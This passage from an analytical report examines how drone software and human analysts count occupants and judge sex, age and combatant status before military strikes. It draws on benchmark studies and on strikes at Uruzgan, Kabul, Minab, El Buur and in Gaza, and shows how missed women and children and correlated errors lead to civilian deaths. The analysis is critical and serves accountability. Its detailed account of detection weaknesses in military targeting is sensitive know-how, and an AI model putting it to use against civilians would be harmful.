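Between 5 and 30, CountVideoBench tests counts of 5 to 12, 18 to 22 and 28 to 30, but its objects are coloured shapes. *UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models count people, animals and many kinds of objects in photographs. OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by 2.5 on average when there were 1 to 10 things to count, and by 11 when there were 11 to 100. A few huge overcounts probably inflate the 2.5 figure, because the average squared error for the same pictures is about 210, far more than misses of two or three could produce. Most of its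 answers for small groups were therefore probably off by less than 2.5. But the test required models to reply with only a number and never refuse, so a wild guess would have looked the same as a good count.

An error of three people matters little in a stadium crowd, but it is serious in the invented roadside group of twelve, where the three people missed could be the two small children and their mother. A count's average error doesn't show which people were missed, and it excludes anyone hidden under a roof.

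It is hard to judge whether counting software would do better or worse on such a group than on these crowds. The failures at the Hajj came mainly from people hiding one another, which a dozen people spread along a road rarely do. But each person may cover only a few pixels, and the video may be shot at night in a place unlike any in the training footage. To find out, researchers would need to test the software on video of small groups filmed from the distances at which military drones operate, and report overcounts and undercounts separately for each group size.

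## How are people counted when a vehicle or building hides them?

Software can count only the people who appear in a picture. When people are inside a car or a house, an analyst or a program has to infer their number from evidence such as how many got in, how big the building is or how many usually live there. The estimate can be badly wrong with no visible sign, because a full house and an empty one may look identical from the air.

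### What roofs and windows conceal

A picture taken from high above a car shows mostly its roof. A lower angle may show the windscreen, but reflections, tinted glass and shade hide much of what is behind it. Thermal cameras do not help much at night, because ordinary glass blocks most of the heat radiation they detect, so the picture shows the warmth of the window instead of the passengers.

An analyst can instead count people as they board. The number inside is the number there at the start, plus everyone who has got in since, minus everyone who has got out. This works only if the camera has followed the vehicle since it was empty, with every door in view. If the vehicle is already moving when the crew first notices it, nobody knows the starting number. The total also misses people who board behind a wall or while the camera is pointing elsewhere. A later stop gives the analyst another chance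 to count, but small children and anyone who is ill or asleep may stay inside.

An analyst can set a minimum by counting the people who were seen getting in and not seen getting out again. The number of seats is a weak guide to the maximum, since the two SUVs and the pickup at Uruzgan carried more than thirty people. If a crew has watched four men board a van that was already parked when the video began, the accurate report is "at least four", because others may already have been inside. A report of "four MAMs" wrongly presents the minimum as the total.

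### Roadside cameras

Some American motorways reserve lanes for cars carrying at least two or three people, and the agencies that run these lanes want cameras to catch drivers who break the rule. Counting people with these cameras is much easier than counting them from a drone. Artan and Paul (2013), in *Occupancy Detection in Vehicles Using Fisher Vector Image Representation*, tested software on 3,000 pictures of front passenger seats from a public road. Their camera faced the windscreen from about 60 feet (18 metres) away, where its view was only about 12 feet wide. It used near-infrared light, which passes through glass far better than heat radiation does and doesn't distract drivers.

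The software only had to classify the front passenger seat as occupied or empty. A face detector was right 92.3 percent of the time, but it missed passengers who had turned away or whose faces were partly covered. A classifier that used the whole picture could also detect a passenger from a shoulder or an arm, and it was right about 96 percent of the time. When it classified only 80 percent of the pictures, its accuracy on those rose above 99 percent. In further tests on tens of thousands of pictures from other roads, accuracy stayed above 95 percent.

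Image classifiers have improved greatly since 2013, so a current system would probably make fewer mistakes. But Artan and Paul left the rear seats, where children usually sit, to a separate part of the system. The chance of a mistake also grows with each seat. If software judged each of five seats with 96 percent accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole car right only about 82 percent of the time. A drone crew also lacks the angle and lighting of a roadside camera, and better software cannot detect passengers who don't appear in the image.

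### The vehicle at Barisha

The 2019 strike in Syria on a vehicle that Maven had detected took place in the village of Barisha, about 300 metres from the compound that US special forces were raiding. According to Shabibi, US forces had pointed most of their surveillance at the compound, which may explain why human observers missed the vehicle. The strike killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat lost an arm. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

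Shabibi doesn't report that the software counted or labelled the occupants, so the commander would have had to judge them largely by the time, the place and the vehicle's movements. A vehicle driving at night near a raid on the leader of Islamic State might be carrying fighters to his rescue, or labourers home from work, as Barakat said this one was.

The men might have died even if Maven had missed the vehicle too, because the helicopter crews could have noticed it themselves. But the case suggests that when software detects more vehicles without providing more information about their occupants, a commander has to judge more unknown people in the same amount of time.

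### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a family home. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The car's driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine of his relatives, including seven children. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The military admitted on 17 September that it had been a mistake.

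This time people found the vehicle, and they followed it for about eight hours. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack involving a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. The observers misidentified the driver, Ahmadi. They mistook his errands for preparations for an attack and wrongly thought he was loading explosives. The New York Times reported that September that he had probably been loading containers of water to take home.

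They also misjudged how many people were in and around it. Relatives said that children ran out to greet Ahmadi when he arrived and that some climbed into the car. According to the Times, the drone's operator had quickly scanned the courtyard and seen one man greet the car, and the military concluded with "reasonable certainty" that the strike would kill no women, children or other noncombatants. The strike killed ten people, of whom the scan had accounted for at most two.

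Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed errors in carrying it out, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law. He said the video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, but that an observer watching live could easily have missed the child. Watching the car for eight hours did little to help the crew count, because the children were somewhere else during that time. Any count of a car's occupants becomes unreliable once the car stops at a house, so the crew would have had to keep watching the courtyard and count again.

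### US estimates for buildings

US forces can use averages to estimate how many people are in a building. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, a 2009 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sets out five levels of analysis for estimating collateral damage. At the lower levels, analysts work out whether a weapon's effects would reach nearby civilian buildings, and whether a different weapon or fuse would prevent this. At the fifth, they estimate casualties using tables that give the number of people to expect in a given floor area, depending on the building's use and whether it is day or night.

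In simplified form, the estimate is *A* × *d* × *f*. Here *A* is the floor area that the weapon would affect, *d* is the density of people from the table, and *f* is the fraction of them whom the weapon would kill or injure. Suppose a missile would destroy a house of 2,000 square feet and harm everyone in it, so that *f* is 1. If the table gave 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1.5 by day, the estimate would be eight casualties at night and three by day. (These densities are invented.)

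Averages like these are useful when an analyst knows nothing else about a building, but on a particular night it might be empty or hold a wedding party. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the method cannot account for passers-by nobody could have predicted. Watching the building for several days would improve the estimate, if there is time and a drone is available.

Analysts look up a building's population density by what the building is used for, so a wrong database entry can do more damage than a wrong average. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the analyst will use the wrong line of the table and may expect no civilians at all.

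### A formula for houses in Gaza

Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an April 2024 +972 Magazine article about Lavender, an AI targeting system. His sources said that after October 2023, the Israeli military used software to estimate how many people were in many of Gaza's houses. The software first estimated how many people had lived in a house before the war, using the building's size and a list of residents. It then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If ten people had lived in a house and half the neighbourhood was thought to have left, the estimate was five.

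The New York Times described a similar model in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. The model relied mainly on mobile phone use across a wider neighbourhood. In earlier campaigns, the military had commonly watched the building it meant to attack.

The formula is unreliable because families tend to leave together. If half the families in a neighbourhood leave, a house of ten holds either ten people or none, so an estimate of five is wrong for every house. The table below shows three ways half the residents of 100 such houses could leave.

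| What the residents do | Occupied houses | People in each occupied house | Formula's estimate for each house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of every family leaves | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Half of the families leave | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Half of the families leave, and the rest shelter two to a house | 25 | 20 | 5 |

In all three cases 500 people remain, and the formula gives the correct total. A planner sending food to the neighbourhood could use it without much harm, but an officer deciding whether to bomb one house needs the number for that house. In the last case, the formula misses 15 of the 20 people in each occupied house.

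An attacker also doesn't choose houses at random. Abraham's sources said that the military often struck men at home and had a system that alerted officers when a man entered his house. If a man still comes home at night, his family is more likely to be there too. The houses under attack would then mostly not be the empty ones that bring the average down to five, so the formula would undercount the people in them. It could overcount where a man had stayed behind alone, but it seems less common for a man to send his family away and keep returning to the same house.

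The estimated share of residents who have left may be wrong, because people without electricity or signal can look in phone data like people who have gone. One source told Abraham that there was "no connection" between the people in a house during the war and those on the pre-war list, and that the military had once bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

These errors can make a strike appear to be within a limit when it exceeds it. According to the Times, an order of 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. If three families of ten sheltered together in a house for ten, there would be 30 people inside, but the formula would still give five.

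The Israeli military told the Guardian in April 2024 that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected collateral damage for each target, and that it uses "a variety of assessment methods and intelligence-gathering measures" to make this as accurate as possible. It told the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but that its forces had kept to the law. Much of this is compatible with the officers' mostly anonymous claims, because an officer can assess each house individually and still use a formula whose main input describes the whole neighbourhood. The military's statements do not establish how often anyone checked the result by watching the house.

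### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults killed, while later reports drawing on US officials put the number of children killed at 123 or more.

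The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military investigation had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. US databases listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. No published account describes an attempt to count the people in the building. An officer who trusted the label would have expected military personnel and had no reason to look for children.

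The school building's military label had once been correct. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite pictures. The building, fewer than 100 yards from the naval installation, stood inside its perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, satellite pictures showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Although the roof hid the people inside, these features were enough to infer that children were likely to be there on a school morning.

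In 2019 an analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag changes to the building, but the tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Other reviews of the building followed, but nobody updated the database.

Cohen writes that the databases also carried alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior officers bypassed them. Two sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets. An alert that a record is old does not show that a building is a school, but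 it is a reason to look at a newer picture, which in this case would have shown the school.

### What is known about AI's part at Minab

Early suspicion fell on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Defense One (2026) reports that Claude was one part of the Maven Smart System at US Central Command, which ran the campaign. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts shows that Claude suggested the school.

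Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, makes the most direct case against blaming AI. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him in March that the site would have been on a target list people had built over decades. Analysts had missed changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school. He may be right that software could have found it, but nobody appears to have given software that task, and Maven was already in use.

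Six months later, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased review, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the review's findings. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures and staff cuts, so the headline overstates AI's role. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the problem at Minab. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

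These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People wrote the label and failed to correct it, years before the strike. If Bloomberg's sources are right, software then helped move from the label to an attack so quickly that staff had little time to check it, and some of them thought the software was checking it. Cohen's report that alerts did exist is harder to reconcile with this. The alerts may have come from a different part of the system, or they may have been so common that commanders treated them as routine. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

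Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The full review might resolve the matter, and investigators submitted a version to Central Command in April. But Common Dreams reported in October that the Pentagon intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission has concluded that the strike may have been a war crime (Yeung, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, 2026).

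The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. It still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so somebody has to act on what it flags. Nobody changed the record after an analyst correctly flagged the school in 2019.

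## How well can software tell men, women and children apart from the air?

Even when no roof hides the people below, a report like "21 MAMs, no females" at Uruzgan depends on somebody judging the sex and age of every person in view. Engineers train most software for judging sex and age on pictures of faces, but from a drone a face is usually a few blurred pixels. The software then has to use a person's outline, clothing, hair, height and walk. In the most detailed published test, software using such cues judged sex well from within 20 metres and much worse from beyond 40. There is less evidence about children, and most of it comes from street cameras.

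### What is left when the face is unreadable

Software relies heavily on clothing and hair to tell men from women. It learns from its training pictures that skirts and long hair usually go with women, and trousers and short hair with men, but these customs differ between countries. In rural Afghanistan, many men wear long, loose shirts and wrap themselves in blankets, while women may wear a burqa or a large shawl. Both kinds of dress hide the outline of the body, and a turban hides hair as well as a headscarf does. Infrared video also removes colour, the cue that finally made the helicopter crews at Uruzgan stop firing.

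Height helps software tell children from adults, but only if the software knows how far away each person is. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) points out that a small child near the camera can look like a tall adult farther off. A steep view makes height harder still to use. If a camera points down at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, a standing person of height *h* appears roughly *h* × cos *θ* tall. That is 87 percent of the true height at 30 degrees, half at 60 degrees, and close to zero from straight above. At 60 degrees, the 50-centimetre difference between a man of 1.75 metres and a child of 1.25 metres shrinks to 25 centimetres, and it may vanish if the man bends down.

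Analysing gait, the way a person walks, requires several video frames of the person walking. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes BRIAR, a US intelligence research programme that aims to identify individuals from 300 metres or more, including from towers and drones. Agencies may therefore have better tools than the published ones.

Flying a drone a few metres higher can make software much worse at recognising people. In *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026), software tried to match people in drone pictures to pictures of the same people taken from the ground. Its first choice was right 36 percent of the time when the drone flew at 10 metres, and 16 percent at 15 metres. Matching a particular person is harder than judging sex, but both tasks use details of clothing and body shape that are harder to see as the drone climbs.

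People find the task hard too. In *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2017), volunteers saw stills of 14 footballers, filmed from no higher than 15 metres. They judged sex correctly 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 98.6 percent for another group who saw photographs of the players' faces. All the players were men, but the remaining 37.4 percent were not all labelled women, because volunteers could also answer "cannot tell". The drone was cheap and the stills were small, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a human check would correct the software's errors.

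### Men and women at 10 to 120 metres

Mbongo, Hambarde and Proença ran the most detailed of these tests in *When Gender is Hard to See* (December 2025). They combined two collections, DetReIDx and AG-ReID.v2, into a set of 638,372 images taken from 10 to 120 metres away in towns and on campuses. The set contains far fewer people than images. AG-ReID.v2's forerunner, described in *Aerial-Ground Person Re-ID* (2023), had 21,983 images of only 388 people.

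The model uses two copies of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The first copy divides the picture into patches and averages them into a summary of the whole person. The second also receives short phrases about hairstyle, upper clothing, lower clothing, footwear and accessories, such as "a person wearing high heels", and gives more weight to the patches that fit each phrase. A final stage combines the two outputs and labels the person as "male", "female" or "unknown".

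The main model was right 76.25 percent of the time. A program that always answered "male" would have been right 57 percent of the time, because that was the share of men among the people in the images. The best of eight rival models scored 76.01 percent, so the new design added little accuracy. Mbongo and colleagues used the same images to choose which stage of training to keep, which tends to raise a score slightly.

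A second version added beards and moustaches to the list of attributes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall for men and for women, was 85.61 percent, against 75.72 percent for the main model. Some of that gain may be artificial. The phrases come from descriptions that human annotators wrote for each picture, which wouldn't be available over a real battlefield. A model that receives a phrase about a beard hardly needs the picture to classify the person as a man. The paper also mentions standard phrases that wouldn't reveal the person's sex, but it isn't clear which kind the model received when it was scored.

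The errors depend on the camera's distance and angle. The table shows the percentage of women in the DetReIDx pictures whom the model failed to recognise as women, and the percentage of men whom it labelled as women. At 90 degrees the camera points straight down, so the distance is the camera's height.

| Distance | 30°: women | 30°: men | 60°: women | 60°: men | 90°: women | 90°: men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
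| Up to 20 m | 6% | 6% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| 20–40 m | 17% | 10% | 25% | 14% | 18% | 17% |
| 40–80 m | 25% | 19% | 35% | 18% | 26% | 16% |
| Over 80 m | 16% | 20% | 29% | 17% | 30% | 14% |

At 60 degrees and 40 to 80 metres, the model recognised 65 percent of the women and 82 percent of the men. In most conditions beyond 20 metres, it made more errors about women than about men. Nearly all of the errors about women labelled them as men, so they would count as possible targets in a strike report.

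AG-ReID.v2 shows the opposite shift. Beyond 40 metres, the model missed only 5 percent of the women but labelled 38 percent of the men as women, up from 24 percent at closer range. Distance therefore does not always make software more likely to label people male. The direction of the error seems to depend on the cameras, the people and their clothes. An engineer can offset a known shift by changing the score at which the software labels someone female, but nobody would know which way to move that score for a new place.

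The exact percentages are uncertain. The paper doesn't specify which version of the model produced them, and they look too high for the main one. Balanced accuracy was higher than the main model's overall figure in 14 of the 15 combinations of collection, angle and distance, which is only possible if most of the images came from the worst combination. The seven-attribute version is a likelier source, and if so, the beard problem also applies to the table. The paper's conclusion also gives different figures, apparently for the same thing. For example, it reports that the model recognised 55 percent instead of 70 from straight above at more than 80 metres. In both sets of figures, performance falls with distance.

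The pictures the model mislabelled suggest some causes of its errors. From directly above, dark hair merged with a dark top. Black clothing at 120 metres had no visible edges, and the model sometimes treated a shadow as part of the body. When two people were in the frame, it could label the wrong one, which might happen often with a family standing close together.

The "unknown" answer is meant to prevent forced guesses, and Mbongo and colleagues write that it does. But they don't report how often the model answered "unknown", or whether it did so on pictures it would otherwise have got wrong. They could hardly have tested this, because all but 145 of the 638,372 images are labelled male or female. The answer may have worked badly, judging by one variant's results. Its balanced accuracy was 78 percent, but its F1 score (a measure that combines recall with the share of labels that are correct,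 averaged over the possible answers) was only 52. If "unknown" had scored zero, the F1 score would be about two-thirds of its expected size, as it was here. Mbongo and colleagues attribute the low score to overfitting, which means the variant learned its training pictures too closely.

### Unfamiliar places and clothes

Five months earlier, in *From One Domain to Another*, the same team (Mbongo, Hambarde and Proença, 2025) tested how accurate such software is on pictures unlike those it was trained on. They trained six models on each of three collections of pedestrian pictures and tested every model on all three. Models trained on pictures from a shopping mall identified sex correctly for 92 to 97 percent of other people in that mall. On PETA, a collection of low-resolution surveillance pictures, the same models were correct for 50 to 75 percent of people. Half the people in PETA are women,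 so the worst model was no more accurate than random guessing.

Common errors included labelling short-haired women, and women in clothes the models associated with men, as male. Some of the women labelled male received scores of 0.95 to 0.99, so an operator who reviewed only low-scoring labels would have missed these errors.

The pictures were taken at ground level, and none of the collections was chosen to represent dress in a war zone, so the test doesn't measure how large the error would be in Yemen or Afghanistan. But just switching from the mall's cameras to PETA's pictures lowered the models' accuracy by between 21 and 47 percentage points, and a change to another country's clothing and a drone's angle could well lower it by more.

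### Why detectors miss children

Software has to detect a child before it can label one. The best-known figures on detection come from *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight detectors on street pictures taken from cars. The pictures contained 591 children and 19,524 adults. The detectors missed 43.9 percent of the children and 23.8 percent of the adults. At night they missed 63 percent of the children and 38 percent of the adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the better detectors, missed 26 percent of the children and only 5 percent of the adults.

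These detectors are now old, and current ones probably miss fewer people of every age. It matters more whether the cause of the gap between children and adults also affects newer software. Li and colleagues suggested that detectors miss children more often because children take up fewer pixels, but they did not compare children with adults who appeared equally small.

An older study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), tried to separate the effect of age from that of size by testing detectors only on people near the camera, so that few would be too small to find. The 24 best detectors all missed children more often than adults, on average about 1.4 times as often. This suggests that size is not the whole explanation, but the evidence is weak because the pictures included only about 40 children, and even near the camera a child is smaller than an adult.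 Brandão suggested that detectors may also miss children because training pictures contain few of them and because children run, crouch and bend more than adults.

Newer work has tested pose instead of age. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, examined about 195,000 pedestrians and found that eight detectors missed people more often in some poses than in others, even after the team excluded the smaller figures. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) reports a simulation that showed the same computer-generated people standing normally and then in unusual poses. The unusual poses cut recall by about 17 percentage points, and most of the loss remained when the figures were equally tall in the picture.

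So detectors can miss people for reasons other than size, and pose is a plausible reason they miss children. The detectors in the 2025 study had the most trouble with people whose legs were together and arms were straight, so a running child might be easier to find than one standing still, while a crouching child might be harder. Neither study separated children from adults. Size probably accounts for part of the gap, but how much is unknown.

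The street results apply only loosely to drones. Everyone looks small from the air, so many adults may be just large enough to detect and many children just too small, which would widen the gap between them. Or the detector may miss so many adults that the gap narrows. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a detector designed for a search drone's small onboard computer. It found 32.7 percent of people in footage from recordings it had trained on, and 12.3 percent in footage from other recordings. A standard detector, which needed about eleven times as much computation, found 54.5 percent. Both rarely found a person who stayed still in earth-coloured clothes. The published figures do not separate children from adults, but a child in dusty clothes waiting beside a car would be hard to detect for the same reasons.

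### Estimating age

Software that detects a child may still label the child as an adult. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection* tested how well software could find people in street scenes and label them "child" or "adult". The software scored 89.2 out of 100 for adults and 32.1 for children, even though it also had laser measurements of distance. Earlier methods had scored 6 or less for children.

Judging age from the whole body is harder than judging sex. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) reports 80.9 percent accuracy for sex and 54.8 percent for age group on ground-level pictures. Commercial tools rely on the face, and *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) reports that Amazon's image-recognition service missed children in ordinary photographs when their faces were not visible.

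The most worrying result for targeting comes from a system that uses cameras to detect child labour. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reports that the system estimates age from the face if it can and otherwise from the body. For children aged six or under, the body estimate was 22.4 years in 89 percent of cases. That is the average age in the system's training data, which it gives when the picture contains no useful information. The site's register listed only four children of that age, so the 89 percent may not hold elsewhere. But any age estimator that must give a number will tend towards the average of its training data, and that average is usually an adult's. A strike report could therefore record a toddler in her father's arms as a 22-year-old, or as a military-age male if the software also labelled her male.

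Researchers have published very little on how well software estimates age from drone images. Some collections of images have suitable labels, but they were not designed to test this. In *The P-DESTRE* (2020), drones filmed student volunteers from about 6 metres up, and more than 90 percent of them were between 18 and 24. *UAV-Human* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) covers people aged 7 to 70, filmed from 2 to 8 metres, but its labels give sex and not age. The pictures in Mbongo's December study have age labels and were taken from up to 120 metres, but the paper reports results only for sex. People also struggle to judge age from drone images. Bindemann's volunteers chose the right ten-year age band for 26.9 percent of the drone stills, and for only 46.4 percent of the face photographs. A boy of 13 and a man of 20 fall in neighbouring bands, and the Uruzgan crew's description of the children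 depended on that difference in age.

### Armed, civilian or combatant

Some software also labels what people are doing. *Eye in the Sky* (2018) describes a drone system that marks 14 points on each person's body, joins them into a skeleton and uses the angles of the limbs to choose between five violent activities and a neutral one. The pictures show 25 volunteers aged 18 to 25. The labels describe posture, so an actor pretending to stab someone should get the same label as an attacker, and a fighter standing with his arms at his sides would be labelled neutral.

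*UAV-Human* covers 155 activities, including digging, fishing and stabbing with a knife. Software that recognised digging perfectly still could not tell a farmer clearing a drainage ditch from a man burying a bomb. US forces in Afghanistan have confused the two. Similarly, recognising a rifle does not identify a fighter in places where villagers and off-duty police carry rifles.

Published tests of software that labels people "civilian" or "combatant" are hard to find, though armed forces may have run some in secret. Such a test would need pictures of people whose true status was known from other evidence. Strike records would be a poor source because where officials recorded unidentified dead men as enemies, the software would learn to do the same.

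Better cameras and larger training sets could reduce most errors about sex and age. But they would not determine who may be attacked, because that depends on what a person does and whether they belong to an armed group. Suppose a district has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 40 of the men are fighters. An adult picked at random has a 2 percent chance of being a fighter. If software correctly labels that adult as male, the chance rises to 4 percent. Where half the adults are men, a correct label can at most double the chance.

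## How do small errors about individuals add up to a wrong decision about a group?

A commander usually decides about a whole convoy or house, so it matters how errors about individuals combine. If software mislabels 35 percent of women as men, the chance that it mislabels all three women in a group is about 4 percent if its errors are independent, but could be as high as 35 percent if they have a common cause. Decisions can also go wrong because most warnings are false, because real targets are rare, or because officers approve only strikes with low casualty estimates. Most of the numbers below come from simple calculations about invented groups. Investigations of real strikes have documented missed civilians and false confirmation, but this section relies on calculation alone for the effects of false warnings and casualty limits.

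### Missing every woman in a group

These calculations use error rates of about 35 percent for women and 18 percent for men, which Mbongo and colleagues measured at 60 degrees and 40 to 80 metres.

Suppose a group includes three women and the software labels no men as women. The commander still learns that the group is not all male if the software misses one or two of the women, but not if it misses all three.

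If the errors are independent, a mistake about one woman does not make a mistake about the next more likely. The chance of missing all three is then 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 4 percent. For six women it is 0.2 percent, so under this assumption large groups look fairly safe.

But people in the same scene share the same light and camera angle, and often wear similar clothes. In the extreme case, the software mislabels every woman in the 35 percent of scenes where the light is bad or the view too steep, and none in the others. It still mislabels 35 percent of women overall, but the chance of mislabelling all three women in a scene is now also 35 percent, and would be the same for a group of any size.

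Real errors probably fall between these extremes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates a panel of AI advisers whose errors partly overlap. Each adviser has a hidden score, which is partly common to the panel and partly its own, and gives a wrong answer when the score crosses a threshold. Applying the same method to the three women gives these results:

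| Correlation between hidden scores | Chance of missing all three women |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (independent errors) | 4% |
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 1 (fully shared errors) | 35% |

Even a weak correlation between errors makes it much more likely that all the members of larger groups of advisers will be wrong together. In the paper's simulation, 14 advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions, compared with about once in 2,000 when the correlation is 0.2.

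When errors are shared, the chance of missing at least one of the three women falls from 73 percent to 35 percent, because the software identifies either all of them or none. That reduction doesn't help a commander who would hold fire if told of even one woman.

Observers at Uruzgan reported no females, although several women were in the vehicles. A US drone strike on a pickup near El Buur, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 shows that a single mistake can be enough to cause a wrong decision. The Intercept (2023), which obtained the Pentagon's investigation, reports that analysts watching the video argued over whether four or five people were inside. Their most experienced analyst later counted six, and Somali officials said there had been seven. The passengers included Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The analysts had mistaken the two for one adult male. Both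 survived the first missile and ran, but the Americans took them for a single survivor and killed them with a second.

Luul was the only woman in the truck, so mislabelling her as a man made all the adults appear to be men. The error may also have changed which rules applied. The Intercept writes that US forces in some countries reportedly applied the "near certainty" standard only to women and children, and a lower standard to civilian men. Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa in 2017, said all military-age males counted as legitimate targets if observers saw them with suspected members of the armed group al-Shabab in its territory. Somali sources said some of the men in the truck were members, but another was a student travelling home for the school break. Under the rule Bolduc described, being seen with those members would have been enough to make the student a target,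 and Luul too once analysts had labelled her a man.

### When several reports are really one

A commander who doubts a report may ask for confirmation. But when several people watch the same video or pass on the same observation, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a convoy is hostile, or odds of 1 to 4. A screener then reports something that is three times as likely to be seen in a hostile convoy as in a harmless one. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. If the pilot and the air controller then repeat the screener's observation, and the commander treats all three reports as independent, the odds rise to 27 to 4, or 87 percent, even though the repetitions added no new information about the convoy.

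*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a formula for how many independent reports would give as much information as a set of reports with correlated errors. If *m* reports are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*, they are equivalent to *m* / (1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)) independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports is equivalent to more than two. The paper is about AI agents that read the same source. Adding agents cannot remove errors in the source or errors shared by all agents built on the same model.

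People are poor at noticing when sources that agree are not independent. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether or not the agreement came from independent primary sources. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the same mistake in a person working with AI, who treats the AI's agreement as independent support and so double-counts the information they both relied on. An operator may do this when checking a label by looking at the same dim picture the software used.

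A second program can also be a weak check on the first. *HiBug2* (2025) sorted pictures into types, such as people lying down or wearing black, to find out where computer-vision models fail. Four object detectors tended to do well or badly on the same types, with an average overlap of 86 percent. For three image classifiers, the overlap among their worst types was only 31 percent. So a second detector may miss the same child as the first, while a second classifier might be more useful for checking a person's sex. But the test did not cover sex labels in drone footage, and two models can struggle with the same type of picture without failing on the same person.

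Asking the same model again is a weak check on its first answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models on following paths in pictures and naming up to eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the model, even though many wrong answers were possible.

Different language models also make some of the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. Replacing both programs with better ones would therefore reduce errors but might make their agreement a less reliable sign of a correct answer.

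Both strikes involved false confirmation. At Uruzgan, the Predator crew's early report of "tactical movement" seemed to support the controller's suspicion of the vehicles, but the report probably came partly from the same expectation of an attack. The Los Angeles Times quotes McHale's finding that the crew "ignored or downplayed" contrary information. After the attack, commanders waited nearly 12 hours to report "ample evidence" of civilian casualties while they sought confirmation, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*.

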